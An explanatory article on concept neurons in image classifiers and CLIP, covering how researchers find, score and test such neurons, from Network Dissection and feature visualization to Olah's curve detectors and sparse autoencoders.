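# Concept neurons in vision and multimodal networks

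## What is a concept neuron, and what would count as evidence for one?

A concept neuron is a single unit in an artificial neural network whose activity tracks something a person can name, such as a curve, a dog's head or Spider-Man. Most known examples come from image classifiers, which sort photographs into a fixed list of categories, and from CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021 that matches images with captions. The units form as training adjusts the network's weights, without anyone programming them, and researchers find them afterwards by recording which inputs make a unit active. They are of practical as well as scientific interest because, if single units carried nameable concepts, a person could read a network's internal state unit by unit.

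Researchers disagree about how often individual neurons are meaningful. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that, after spending thousands of hours studying individual neurons, they came to believe that the typical neuron is understandable, or failing that, the typical combination of neurons. They also say that some people in the field take meaningful neurons almost for granted, while others think earlier reports were mistaken. Neuroscientists have a related argument about concept cells, cells in the human medial temporal lobe that respond to one person or place across pictures and names.

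### Neurons, layers and directions

In the simplest kind of network, a neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. A common function, ReLU, keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. In a toy example from Feucht and Bau's *Neuron Interpretation* (2024), inputs of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 with weights of 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 give a sum of 0.666, which is the neuron's activation. Another neuron in the same layer has only negative weights, so its sum is negative and its activation is zero.

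A convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers in the 2010s, slides a small filter of weights across the image and computes the same kind of weighted sum at each stop. The first layer of AlexNet, an influential classifier from 2012, has 96 filters of 11 by 11 pixels that move four pixels at a time. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, called a channel or feature map. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reserves "neuron" for one position in the grid, while Feucht and Bau treat the whole channel as one neuron. The channel is the more natural choice for questions about concepts, since the same filter responds to a dog's head on the left or right of a picture. To get one activation per image, researchers usually take the largest value in the grid or the average.

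A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, 49 of them if the image is 224 pixels wide and each patch is 32, and turns each patch into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of blocks. In each block, an attention step moves information between patches, and a small feed-forward network processes each patch's list separately through a hidden layer that often has several thousand units. "Neuron" usually means one of those hidden units. It has one activation per patch, so its output is a coarse grid over the image. Some people also use the word for a single entry in the list that travels from block to block. Such an entry is a weaker candidate for a concept neuron because no function like ReLU acts on the entries one at a time, which gives less reason to expect a concept to correspond to any one of them.

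The activations of a whole layer also form a list, which in the toy case is (0.67, 1.57, 0.00). This list is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, so a layer of 4,096 neurons has a space with 4,096 axes. A direction in this space is a weighted combination of neurons. If the activations are a₁, a₂, a₃ and the weights are w₁, w₂, w₃, the activity along the direction is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + w₃a₃. A single neuron is a direction with one weight set to 1 and the others to 0, but most directions combine several neurons. These combinations can also be meaningful. In *Feature Visualization*, for example, adding a neuron for "black and white" to one for "mosaic" gave a direction that responded most strongly to a black and white mosaic. A feature is a property that the network represents, on one neuron or along some other direction.

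In a local code, each concept has its own neuron. The output layer of a classifier is designed this way. AlexNet has 1,000 output neurons, one per category, and the correct output for a tiger shark is 1 on the tiger shark neuron and 0 on all the others. In a distributed code, a concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Three on-off neurons can represent three things with a local code or up to eight with a distributed one. With the distributed code, though, two things present at once may blend into a pattern that means something else. Networks can even represent more features than they have neurons by giving the features overlapping directions, which is called superposition.

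Designers do not choose how a network's intermediate layers encode concepts, so researchers have to find out by experiment. Finding one good concept neuron does not settle the question, because the same concept may also be spread over the rest of the layer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) describe a similar difficulty in neuroscience, where the activity of individual cells is often not enough to explain how a brain computes something, and researchers also study the codes of whole populations.

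### How CLIP works

CLIP learns from captions instead of a list of categories. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, gathered 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet and trained two networks together. The image encoder turns a picture into a vector; it is a convolutional network in five of the versions they trained and a vision transformer in three. The text encoder, also a transformer, turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Each training step takes a batch of N pairs (N was 32,768) and compares every image with every caption by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. Training raises the similarity of the N matching pairs and lowers that of the N² − N mismatched ones, which is why the method is called "contrastive". To classify a photograph, CLIP encodes the names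 of the candidate categories as text and picks the one whose vector is most similar to the photograph's. This objective encourages the image encoder to respond similarly to a photograph and a drawing of Spider-Man, since the captions of both may name him, but it doesn't require the shared response to come from a single neuron.

### Correlation, exclusivity and use

Someone who reports a "dog neuron" may mean that the neuron is more active, on average, when a dog is in the picture (correlation), that it responds only to dogs (exclusivity), or that the network relies on it to process inputs involving dogs (use). People often shift from one claim to another, but evidence for one is rarely evidence for the others.

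Neurons often correlate with a concept without responding to it exclusively. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1, a classifier trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. It correlates with cats, but calling it a cat neuron would be wrong. Such a neuron is called polysemantic, while one that responds to a single concept is called monosemantic. A neuron could also respond exclusively to snow without the network using it, if later layers get their information about snow from elsewhere. And the network can use neurons that aren't exclusive to one concept, because later layers can combine several polysemantic neurons to recover a single concept.

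In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) attribute much of the confusion to images. A striking image of what excites a neuron encourages people to assume that it represents the neuron's behaviour generally, that the neuron is responsible for a well-defined part of the task, and that the neuron is typical of the network. None of this follows from the image. They are equally wary of selectivity scores, which measure how much more strongly a neuron responds to one class of input than to the rest, because a high score can also encourage people to infer what a neuron does from what it responds to.

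### Precision and recall

Even the claim of correlation needs care, because "tracks the concept" can mean high precision or high recall. Precision is the share of the neuron's activating images that show the concept. Recall is the share of images of the concept that activate the neuron.

Suppose a collection of 1,000,000 images includes 10,000 that show the concept, and a neuron fires strongly on 100 images, 90 of which show it. Its precision is 90/100, or 90%, but its recall is 90/10,000, or 0.9%. A researcher who looks only at those 100 images may conclude that the neuron is a complete detector, even though it did not fire strongly on the other 9,910 images that show the concept. The correlation is still real, since the concept is 90 times more common among the 100 images than in the whole collection. Overall accuracy would not reveal the low recall, because the neuron, treated as a yes-or-no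 test, is right on about 99.01% of the images, and a neuron that never fired would be right on 99%.

In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) describe a neuron in AlexNet. Of the 60 images that activated it most, 59 showed monarch butterflies. It therefore counted as a monarch butterfly detector under a criterion then in use, which required more than 75% of the top 60 images to come from one category. But the collection held 1,241 monarch butterflies, so the top 60 contained only about 5% of them. The rest were spread across the whole range of activation, and 72 produced none. Lowering the threshold includes more butterflies, but also many more images of other things. Gale and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to some unidentified feature that is more common in monarch butterflies than in other categories. This seems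 a fair reading, and it is a much weaker claim than that the neuron detects butterflies.

Low recall can also mean that the label is too broad. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, imagine a neuron that fires for dogs and cats but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. If one checks only the images on which it fires, "animal" fits as perfectly as "pet" does, and only the silent images show that "animal" is wrong. (Oikarinen and colleagues swap the two terms. They treat the label as a prediction of the neuron's firing, so their "recall" is what is called precision above.)

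### What the different kinds of evidence can show

The easiest evidence to collect is a set of dataset examples, usually the images in a collection that activate the neuron most strongly. These are real and often varied inputs, and they are a good source of hypotheses. By themselves they show little more than a correlation, because things that often appear together in photographs also appear together in the examples. If all the top images show dogs on lawns, the neuron might respond to dogs, fur or grass.

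Looking at responses over the whole activation range is more informative, because a second meaning may appear only at middling levels. It is also the only way to estimate recall. *Curve Detectors*, a study of InceptionV1 neurons that respond to curves, classified images at different strengths of activation and concluded that any second function would have to be rare. This is about as close as the method can come to showing that a neuron responds to only one thing, because the neuron may also respond to something that is not in the image collection.

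Synthetic stimuli let the experimenter vary one property and hold the others fixed, which photographs seldom allow. Olah and colleagues drew curves at many orientations and curvatures, on various backgrounds, and found that each neuron fired only for curves near its own orientation and did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners. Such tests are well suited to measuring invariance, the tendency to respond to the same thing however it appears. Changes in colour, brightness and texture had little effect on the curve neurons' responses. The method is limited because experimenters can vary only the properties they think of, and because a dog's head is much harder to draw on demand than a curve, and an abstract idea is harder still.

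Feature visualization starts from random noise, rather than a collection of images, and changes the pixels step by step to raise the neuron's activation. Everything in the finished picture is there because it raised the activation, so the method can separate causes from things that merely accompany them, which dataset examples cannot do. But a picture may show only part of what the neuron responds to. In *Feature Visualization*, the first picture for one InceptionV1 neuron suggested that it responded to the tops of dogs' heads, with eyes. Further pictures, required to differ from one another, pointed to fur texture instead. The dataset examples supported this, since they included a spoon whose surface resembled dog fur.

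Feature visualizations may not reflect how a neuron responds to natural images. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, added circuitry to InceptionV1 that made feature visualization produce arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. Few networks will have been deliberately altered in this way, but they also found that ordinary networks process feature visualizations largely along different paths from natural images. A feature visualization therefore shows that a certain pattern can activate the neuron, but not whether the same pattern activates it in photographs.

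All four methods examine what makes a neuron active. They can't establish whether the network uses that activity, which requires looking at the rest of the network.

A neuron's incoming weights show how the network computes its response, and its outgoing weights show which later neurons receive that response. In InceptionV1, simpler curve neurons excite a curve neuron when they lie along the right arc and inhibit it when their orientation is opposed, and the curve neuron's output goes to neurons for circles and spirals. *Curve Circuits* (2021) describes artificial neurons with weights set by hand on the same principle, which behaved much like the originals across a range of synthetic curves. This is strong evidence that the paper's account of the mechanism is right. But reading weights requires already knowing what the neighbouring neurons mean, and it becomes laborious when they are polysemantic,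 because a connection between two neurons with five meanings each has to be read as 25 connections. A connection also shows only that one neuron can affect another, not how much the network's answer depends on that effect.

Ablation tests the dependence directly by switching the neuron off, usually by fixing its activation at zero, and measuring what changes. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classifying network in which removing a single "snow" neuron lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%. Such a result shows that the neuron contributes to that category, though it may contribute to others too. A null result is harder to interpret, because other neurons may carry the same information. As Leavitt and Morcos stress, removing a neuron from a trained network also cannot show whether the network needed a selective neuron in the first place, because it was trained with that neuron present.

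Finding a neuron that fires for curves doesn't show whether a network relies on single curve-selective neurons or on curves represented across many neurons. A sharper proposed test is to ablate, or switch off, parts of the network and measure its accuracy on round objects. If the network relies on single neurons, ablating a curve-selective neuron should reduce accuracy, and the more selective the neuron, the larger the drop should be. If it relies on many neurons together, ablating a direction that combines several of them should reduce accuracy more than ablating any one of them.

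## How were neurons that match objects first found and counted?

Until 2009, researchers had few ways to find meaningful neurons beyond a network's first layer. A first-layer neuron is easy to inspect because its weights apply directly to pixels, so researchers can plot them as a picture. These pictures often look like pen strokes in networks trained on handwritten digits, and like edges in networks trained on natural images. A deeper neuron's weights apply to the outputs of other neurons, so plotting them shows nothing recognisable.

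Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, instead searched for the image that makes a deeper neuron most active, which is the idea behind feature visualization. If h(θ, x) is the neuron's activation when a network with weights θ receives image x, the search is for

x* = arg max h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

The condition on the right keeps the overall size of the pixel values constant. Without it, the search could raise the activation just by making every value larger. The procedure meets this condition by rescaling the image after each change to the pixels.

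Erhan and colleagues tried this on small networks trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel images of digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. The search can end at a different peak each time, so they ran it from nine random starting points for each neuron. Most runs gave roughly the same picture, and each picture mostly activated its own neuron and not the neighbouring ones. On the digits, as Feucht and Bau describe the results, early neurons favoured lines and curves in particular positions and late ones favoured entire digits. Erhan and colleagues thought it counter-intuitive that single neurons in deeper layers could be interpreted. But they judged the pictures by eye and did not measure how well any neuron's activity matched a category.

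### A face neuron trained without labels

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) asked whether something like a grandmother cell, a hypothetical brain cell that responds to only one concept, could form without anyone labelling the concept. They trained a nine-layer autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input, on frames from 10 million YouTube videos. The network had a billion weights and took three days to train on 1,000 machines.

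They then tested each neuron as a face detector on 37,000 images, of which 13,026 showed faces and the rest random objects from ImageNet. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds and kept the most accurate one. The best neuron in the network classified 81.7% of the images correctly.

Answering "no face" every time would have scored 64.8%, and the neuron avoided a little under half of the errors this rule makes. The best neuron in the same network before training reached 67%. The best of 100,000 random patches from the training images, each compared directly with the test images, reached 74%. The trained neuron beat that by about eight percentage points, which reflects what the deep network had learned beyond simple matching. The neuron and its threshold were both chosen for their accuracy on the test images, which inflates the result somewhat, but the patches had the same advantage.

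At 81.7% accuracy, the neuron misclassified about 6,800 images. That accuracy is consistent with the neuron missing about half of the faces, or with about a third of the images it flagged not being faces. The neuron was useful for detecting faces but was far from a grandmother cell.

There is better evidence that the neuron had learned something about faces. When Le and colleagues removed images with detectable faces from the training set and trained again, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%. The original neuron also kept responding when the researchers shifted, enlarged or turned faces, although they used only ten faces for each test. Other neurons reached about 75% for cat faces and 77% for human bodies, compared with 67 to 68% for the best patches. The paper's other well-known result, 15.8% accuracy on 22,000 ImageNet categories, came from the whole network after further training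 with labels, so it is little evidence of what any single neuron contributed.

### Object neurons in a network that learned scenes

The face neuron was one example picked from a very large network. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) tried to describe every neuron in a layer. They trained the AlexNet design on 2.4 million photographs with 205 scene labels, such as "bedroom" or "art gallery", and compared it with the same design trained on ImageNet. Scenes were a good choice because they are made of objects, but the training labels did not mention any. If neurons for beds and lamps still formed, it must have been because they helped the network tell scenes apart.

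The researchers first checked that objects mattered to the network's answers. They took images that the network classified correctly and removed one labelled object or surface at a time, choosing the one whose removal least lowered the score for the correct scene, until the network misclassified the image. The bed remained in 87% of the reduced bedroom images, the wall in 28% and the window in 21%.

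To find which part of an image a neuron responded to, the researchers took the images that activated it most and made about 5,000 copies of each, covering a different small square in every copy. If covering a square changed the activation a lot, the neuron was responding to that part of the image. They then showed crowd workers these regions from each neuron's top 60 images. The workers named the common theme and marked the images that did not fit it. In each layer, about 60% of the neurons had a theme that fit more than 75% of their images.

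In the last convolutional layer of the scene network, 141 of the 256 neurons detected objects. Fifteen of these responded to buildings, nine to people and six to lamps, and each lamp neuron favoured a different kind of lamp. The ImageNet network had 15 dog neurons in the same layer, which is unsurprising because ImageNet has so many animal categories.

The number of neurons for an object correlated with how often the object appeared in a set of annotated scenes (0.54), but it correlated more strongly with the number of scene categories for which the object was the most informative clue (0.84). This supports the view that training produces neurons for objects that help with the task, not simply for those that appear most often.

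The weak point is the 75% criterion. AlexNet's monarch butterfly neuron met it even though most images of monarch butterflies were outside the neuron's top 60. But Zhou and colleagues also tested the object neurons on fully annotated scenes, and report that many of them outlined their objects very well.

### How Network Dissection scores a neuron

Crowd workers could label a few hundred neurons, but newer networks had many thousands. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) replaced the workers with a labelled image collection and a formula.

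The collection, Broden, merges five existing datasets and covers 1,197 concepts, including colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, though texture and scene labels apply to the whole image. A pixel can have several labels, so one on the leg of a black cat is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

The method runs every image through the network and records a neuron's activation at every position. It sets a threshold that only the top 0.5% of these activations exceed, enlarges the neuron's coarse grid to the size of the image and marks the pixels above the threshold. These pixels are the neuron's active region, A. For each concept, with labelled region C, the method then computes the intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both regions divided by the number in at least one:

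IoU = |A ∩ C| / |A ∪ C|.

It adds up both counts over the whole collection before dividing, leaving out images that have no labels of the concept's kind.

Suppose the active region has 1,000 pixels, the concept region has 3,000 and they share 500. The union is 1,000 + 3,000 − 500 = 3,500 pixels. We subtract 500 because adding the two regions counts the shared pixels twice. The score is 500/3,500, or about 0.14. Half of the active region lies on the concept, but it covers only a sixth of the concept. The parts of the concept that a neuron misses lower its score, whereas a list of top images does not account for them.

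Bau and colleagues call a neuron a detector if its score for some concept is above 0.04. If several concepts pass, the neuron gets the label with the highest score. They usually report the number of "unique detectors", which is the number of different concepts with at least one detector, so ten dog detectors count once.

### The counts by layer, architecture and training task

Bau and colleagues checked the labels against descriptions that people had written for the neurons of a scene-trained AlexNet. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) broke the results down by type of concept. The table counts the neurons for which raters accepted a human description, and its last two columns show how often raters thought a description fitted most of the neuron's top image patches.

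| Layer | Neurons | Accepted description | Colour or texture | Object | Human descriptions that fitted | Network Dissection labels that fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 57 | 55 | 2 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 256 | 126 | 98 | 22 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 384 | 247 | 108 | 109 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 384 | 258 | 91 | 127 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 256 | 194 | 35 | 114 | 91% | 71% |

Colours and textures dominate the early layers, and objects dominate the last one. The automatic labels are also best in the last layer, but even there raters rejected 29% of them. Labels in the first layer are worse partly because Broden's colours and textures describe only a minority of its neurons well.

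In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted the object detectors in the last convolutional layer of two architectures. AlexNet had 49 detectors for 21 objects after training on ImageNet, and 81 for 40 objects after training on scenes. ResNet, a much deeper network, had 858 detectors for 75 objects after training on ImageNet, and 774 for 84 objects after training on scenes. Training on scenes gave both networks detectors for a wider range of objects, but it gave ResNet fewer detectors in total.

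Bau and colleagues rank ResNet first by number of unique detectors, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and suggest that depth helps. Layer size explains at least part of this, because ResNet's last layer has 2,048 neurons and AlexNet's has 256. The scene-trained AlexNet had detectors for about four times as many different objects as ResNet, relative to layer size. The longer 2017 paper acknowledges that the measure may favour large networks and reports that VGG has the highest ratio of unique detectors to neurons.

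The training task made a large difference to which detectors a network developed, even when the architecture stayed the same. Self-supervised networks, which learn from a puzzle made from the images themselves, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. A network that learned to add colour to black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input had no colour. Training on captions produced many object detectors in a small ResNet. Like the 2014 findings on lamps and beds, these results fit the idea that neurons come to match the concepts a task requires.

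Retraining on a new task can also change a neuron's role. When the researchers retrained an AlexNet from ImageNet on scenes, 139 of the 256 neurons in its last convolutional layer still detected the same concept, while one that had detected white dogs now detected waterfalls. When a neuron's concept changed, the old and new concepts often looked alike in colour or texture.

High accuracy does not require many detectors, however. Batch normalization, a common technique that rescales activations during training, substantially reduced the number of detectors in an AlexNet, while accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%. Random mixtures of a layer's neurons keep all of the layer's information but matched 80% fewer concepts than the neurons did.

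### Is a score of 0.04 enough for a detector?

A score of 0.04 is well above chance. An active region scattered at random over 0.5% of the pixels would be expected to score at most 0.005, even for a concept that filled every image. Picking the best of 1,197 labels makes a lucky match more likely, but luck probably doesn't explain why colours appear in early layers and objects in late ones.

The score is also low partly because of how it is calculated. The active region is so small that a concept covering 10% of all pixels can't score much above 0.05, however precisely the neuron detects it.

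Still, a threshold of 0.04 allows a very poor match. If the neuron's active region covers 1,000 pixels and the concept covers 3,000, as above, an overlap of 154 pixels is enough to pass. About 85% of the active region would then lie outside the concept, and about 95% of the concept would be unmarked. Even the neurons that Bau and colleagues chose to display on their project page score only about 0.06 to 0.29. Gale and colleagues found that neurons labeled "object detectors" missed many of their objects, raised many false alarms, or both.

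The number of detectors found also depends on the counting method. In the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on scenes, the crowd workers in 2014 found 141 object neurons, the later raters accepted 114, and the overlap score gives 81. The labels also depend on the activation threshold. In one example, two neurons matched paintings and horses at the 0.5% threshold, but both matched "brown" best at looser thresholds.

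Bau and colleagues reply that changing the cut-off changes how many detectors each network has but not how the networks rank. That is a good defence of using the method to compare networks, but it doesn't justify calling a neuron with a score of 0.04 a detector. "A neuron that correlates with the concept" would be more accurate.

### From a fixed list to free text

Network Dissection can only find concepts that are in Broden. It would miss a neuron for the corner of a room, and it might miss one for the leg of a wooden stool, because that neuron would cover too little of the area labeled "chair" to pass the threshold. Adding a concept means outlining it by hand in many images.

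*Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) updated the method and reduced this work by using a separate network to outline the concepts. It also loosened the activation threshold, counting the top 1% of activations as active instead of the top 0.5%. The vocabulary was still limited to concepts that the separate network could recognise. Later methods, such as CLIP-Dissect, use models that connect images with language, so adding a concept takes only a word or phrase.

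*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) presents a recent example, a tool built on CLIP and similar models. SemanticLens collects the images that activate a neuron most, crops each to the part responsible for the activation and runs the crops through CLIP's image encoder. It represents the neuron by the average of the resulting vectors; about 30 images were enough for a stable average on ImageNet. Because CLIP places text in the same space, a user can type "dog" and find the neurons whose vectors are closest to the vector for that word. The tool first subtracts each neuron's similarity to an empty text template, so that the template's wording does not affect the search.

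SemanticLens can also label the neurons in a network. It still uses a list of concepts chosen in advance, and gives each neuron the closest one, or none if nothing is close enough. But the list consists of words, so adding a thousand more takes almost no extra work. The method can compare two networks without labels by matching each neuron in one to the closest neuron in the other.

A drawback of the larger vocabulary is that a label now depends on how well CLIP represents the images, which is a particular concern for specialised material such as medical scans. The vector also comes only from a neuron's top images, so it doesn't reflect recall, which the overlap score did. A neuron that responds to every dog and one that responds to a tenth of them could have nearly the same vector.

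## What did Olah and colleagues find inside an image classifier?

Network Dissection compares each neuron with a list of labels, but it doesn't examine how the neuron computes its response or what later layers do with it. Chris Olah and his collaborators, first at Google and then at OpenAI, studied both questions in one network, InceptionV1 (also known as GoogLeNet). In 2017 they improved the pictures that show what a neuron responds to, and by 2020 they were using those pictures to interpret the weights between neurons.

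### Getting usable pictures from a deep network

Without further constraints, the image search that Erhan and colleagues introduced in 2009 tends to produce fine, noisy patterns when applied to a network like InceptionV1. These patterns excite the neuron strongly but do not occur in photographs. *Feature Visualization* traces the noise partly to layers that skip or pool neighbouring positions, because these layers put checkerboard patterns into the gradient, the signal that determines how each pixel should change.

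There are several remedies, each with a drawback. Penalising differences between neighbouring pixels removes noise, but it also removes real edges. Shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly before every step favours patterns that still activate the neuron after these small changes. Adding a separate model of natural images gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the network and which from the model. The search also works better when it adjusts waves of different widths instead of individual pixels, with the waves scaled so that fine detail has no advantage.

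To get varied pictures of what activates a neuron, the researchers optimised several at once and added a reward for differences between them. They measured how strongly each pair of channels in a layer was active in the same places in each picture, then compared these measurements between pictures. For one neuron, this produced pictures of several types of ball. The reward can also add irrelevant details, such as stray eyes.

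Google's announcement of *Feature Visualization* describes a progression through the layers from edges to textures, patterns, parts and objects. The visualizations do not show how one stage produces the next.

### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* proposes an account of how the stages connect, in the form of three claims:

- Features are the fundamental units of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and researchers can study and understand them rigorously.
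- Weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can also understand. A circuit is a set of features and the weights between them, often with fewer than a dozen features.
- Similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. This is the universality claim.

Olah and colleagues call the claims speculative and compare them to three claims Theodor Schwann made about biological cells in 1839, one of which was badly wrong.

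Olah and colleagues framed their claim about features in terms of directions from the start. They mostly discussed single neurons because they often found them the most helpful unit, but they allowed that combinations of neurons would sometimes work better. A neuron with several unrelated meanings therefore doesn't refute the claim. The drawback is that the claim is very hard to refute, since a layer has infinitely many directions and a feature missing from every neuron might still lie along one of them. The evidence for it has to come from features that researchers have examined closely.

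### Seven arguments for curve detectors

Olah and colleagues examined curve detectors most closely. InceptionV1 has ten of these neurons in mixed3b, a layer near the end of its early stages. Each responds to curved lines and boundaries in a different orientation, with a radius of around 60 pixels. Curve detectors were a good test case because they fall between edge detectors, which most researchers accept that networks have, and detectors for ears or faces, which many doubt exist.

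Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves:

1. Feature visualization reliably produces curves, so curves can cause the neurons to fire.
2. The ImageNet photographs that activate a neuron strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately contain flatter or slightly rotated ones.
3. Drawn curves activate a neuron only near its preferred orientation.
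4. When the researchers rotated a photograph that activated one neuron, its activity faded and the neuron for the next orientation became active. The neurons therefore respond to rotated versions of the same shape.
5. The weights leading into a neuron amount to a method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that receive its output respond to shapes made of curves.
7. Neurons with weights set by hand, following the researchers' understanding of the method, behave much like the originals.

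The seven arguments are strong together because they have different weaknesses, but they are less conclusive about whether the neurons respond only to curves. One member of the team sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly each had activated a particular curve neuron. Strong activations nearly always came from curves, but they were rare. When each level of activation is weighted by how often it occurs, clear and imperfect curves account for about 55% of the neuron's total output. The team attributes the rest to noise and to faint curves that the labeller missed, and they could trace the activation to a subtle curve in many of these images. That explanation is plausible but relies on the team's reading of the images. Because clear curves were rare and some labels were wrong, the team also could not give a useful figure for recall. None of the seven arguments measures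 how much accuracy the network would lose without its curve neurons.

### How the weights detect a curve

The curve neurons get much of their input from simpler curve neurons in the previous layer. A 5-by-5 grid of weights connects an earlier neuron to a later one, with one weight for each position at which the earlier neuron can be active. If both neurons prefer the same orientation, the positive weights form the shape of the curve, surrounded by weights that are zero or slightly negative.

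As a made-up example, suppose five of the 25 positions lie on the arc and have weights of 1, and the other 20 have weights of −0.2. If the early neuron has an activation of 1 at each position on the arc and 0 elsewhere, it contributes 5 to the later neuron's sum. If the same five activations lie in a straight row that crosses the arc once, it contributes 1 − 4 × 0.2 = 0.2. The later neuron responds strongly to small pieces of curve only when they are arranged along a larger one.

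A curve changes direction along its length, so early neurons with slightly different orientations also contribute, and their weights are stronger on the side of the arc they match better. Early neurons with the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the arc. This pattern of weights rotates with the later neuron's preferred orientation, so someone who understands one curve neuron understands much of how the other nine work.

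The grids are a slight simplification. InceptionV1 compresses the previous layer's output into fewer channels before applying the 5-by-5 filter. The researchers multiplied the weights from these two steps together, ignoring a ReLU between them. They also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

The handmade version tests whether the simplification leaves out anything essential. It uses about 50,000 weights to combine edges into lines and small curves, and those into full curves. In *Curve Circuits*, the handmade neurons closely match the original ones, which shows that this method is enough to detect drawn curves. But they handle changes in colour and texture less well, so the description does not cover everything the original neurons do.

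### A feature nobody expected, and a circuit for dog heads

The researchers also found high-low frequency detectors, which they had not expected. This helps answer the possible objection that people find curve detectors because they expect to find them. Frequency here means how quickly brightness varies across an image, so fine texture has a high frequency and a blurred background has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes 15 neurons in the layer before mixed3b that respond to high frequency on one side and low frequency on the other. They fire for a microphone's mesh against an out-of-focus background and for an MP3 player's brushed metal beside its shiny screen.

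Most of their strong incoming weights come from two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine texture and another that responds to smooth areas. Fine-texture neurons on the left excite a detector for fine texture on the left, and those on the right inhibit it. The smooth-area neurons do the reverse. Neither group is very selective for orientation, so the detector's orientation comes from this arrangement.

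The network appears to use these neurons to find the edges of objects, especially when the background is blurred. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the strongest connections to them, eight help detect boundaries. These boundary neurons mostly respond the same way whichever side has the finer texture, which makes sense if their role is only to detect where one object ends and another begins.

The dog-head circuit shows how a network can build a more abstract feature that does not depend on which way the dog is facing. Olah and colleagues found that InceptionV1 has separate pathways for heads facing left and heads facing right, rather than simply responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. The pathways run in parallel over three layers and inhibit each other, and then both excite neurons that respond to a head facing either way. Position also matters, so a neuron for a head and neck facing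 left, for example, responds to the head only on the correct side of the neck.

The evidence for this circuit is weaker than for curves. Some information about heads also bypasses both pathways and reaches the later neurons directly. *Zoom In* bases its account on interpreting the neurons and reading the weights between them. The researchers still planned to test this account by editing the weights, to see whether, for example, damaging the left-facing pathway makes the final neurons miss dogs that face left.

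### The cat neuron that also responds to cars

The same researchers published some of the best evidence against reading a network one neuron at a time. The polysemantic neuron 4e:55 (number 55 in the layer mixed4e) responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The optimised pictures suggest that these don't share some subtle property, since they show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things. *Feature Visualization* had already described this neuron in 2017 and concluded that neurons are not necessarily the right units for understanding a network.

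Combinations of neurons, the obvious alternative to single neurons, were not clearly better. In the same article, random combinations often seemed to have a meaning, but less often than single neurons did, and the researchers admitted that they had almost no idea how to choose good combinations.

*Zoom In* also describes a feature that moves from one neuron to many. A neuron in mixed4c detects cars by combining windows at the top of its receptive field with wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally clean car neuron, and the earlier neuron's output goes to several neurons that mainly respond to other things, particularly dogs. The clean car neuron in the earlier layer suggests that the network did not simply fail to separate cars from dogs. Olah and colleagues conclude that the mixing is an example of superposition.

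Mixed neurons were a serious problem for the study of circuits, which depends on knowing what each neuron means. In 2020 the team hoped to "unfold" them into separate features but had no general method for doing so.

### Looking at the curve neurons again

Sparse autoencoders later provided such a method. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned set. If x is the list of activations, the approximation is

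x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …,

where b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f(x) is the activity of the feature along it. A penalty on activity during training keeps most of the features at zero for any one input.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied this method to the network's first five layers. There were gaps between some of the ten curve neurons, which earlier studies had described as covering every orientation. The autoencoder found features that closely matched the known curve neurons and others that responded to curves in the missing orientations. No single neuron was tuned to those orientations, so the earlier studies could not have found these detectors by looking at neurons one at a time.

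The method also separated some mixed neurons. The 2020 team had reported a "double curve" neuron that responded to curves in two very different orientations. The autoencoder split it mainly into three features, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. When Gorton increased the penalty on activity, the double feature became weaker and the two single ones stronger. This suggests that the double feature was a flaw in the first autoencoder, but it also shows that the features depend on a setting the researcher chooses. The original team could not classify one neuron in an earlier layer, and the autoencoder split it into features for brightness gradients, colour contrast and edge-like patterns.

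Gorton calls the paper a very early report and presents examples without a systematic count, so it does not show how many of InceptionV1's mixed neurons split this cleanly into separate features. The missing curve detectors are still important because they support the claim that features are directions and show that even the best-studied family of neurons did not include all of the network's curve features.

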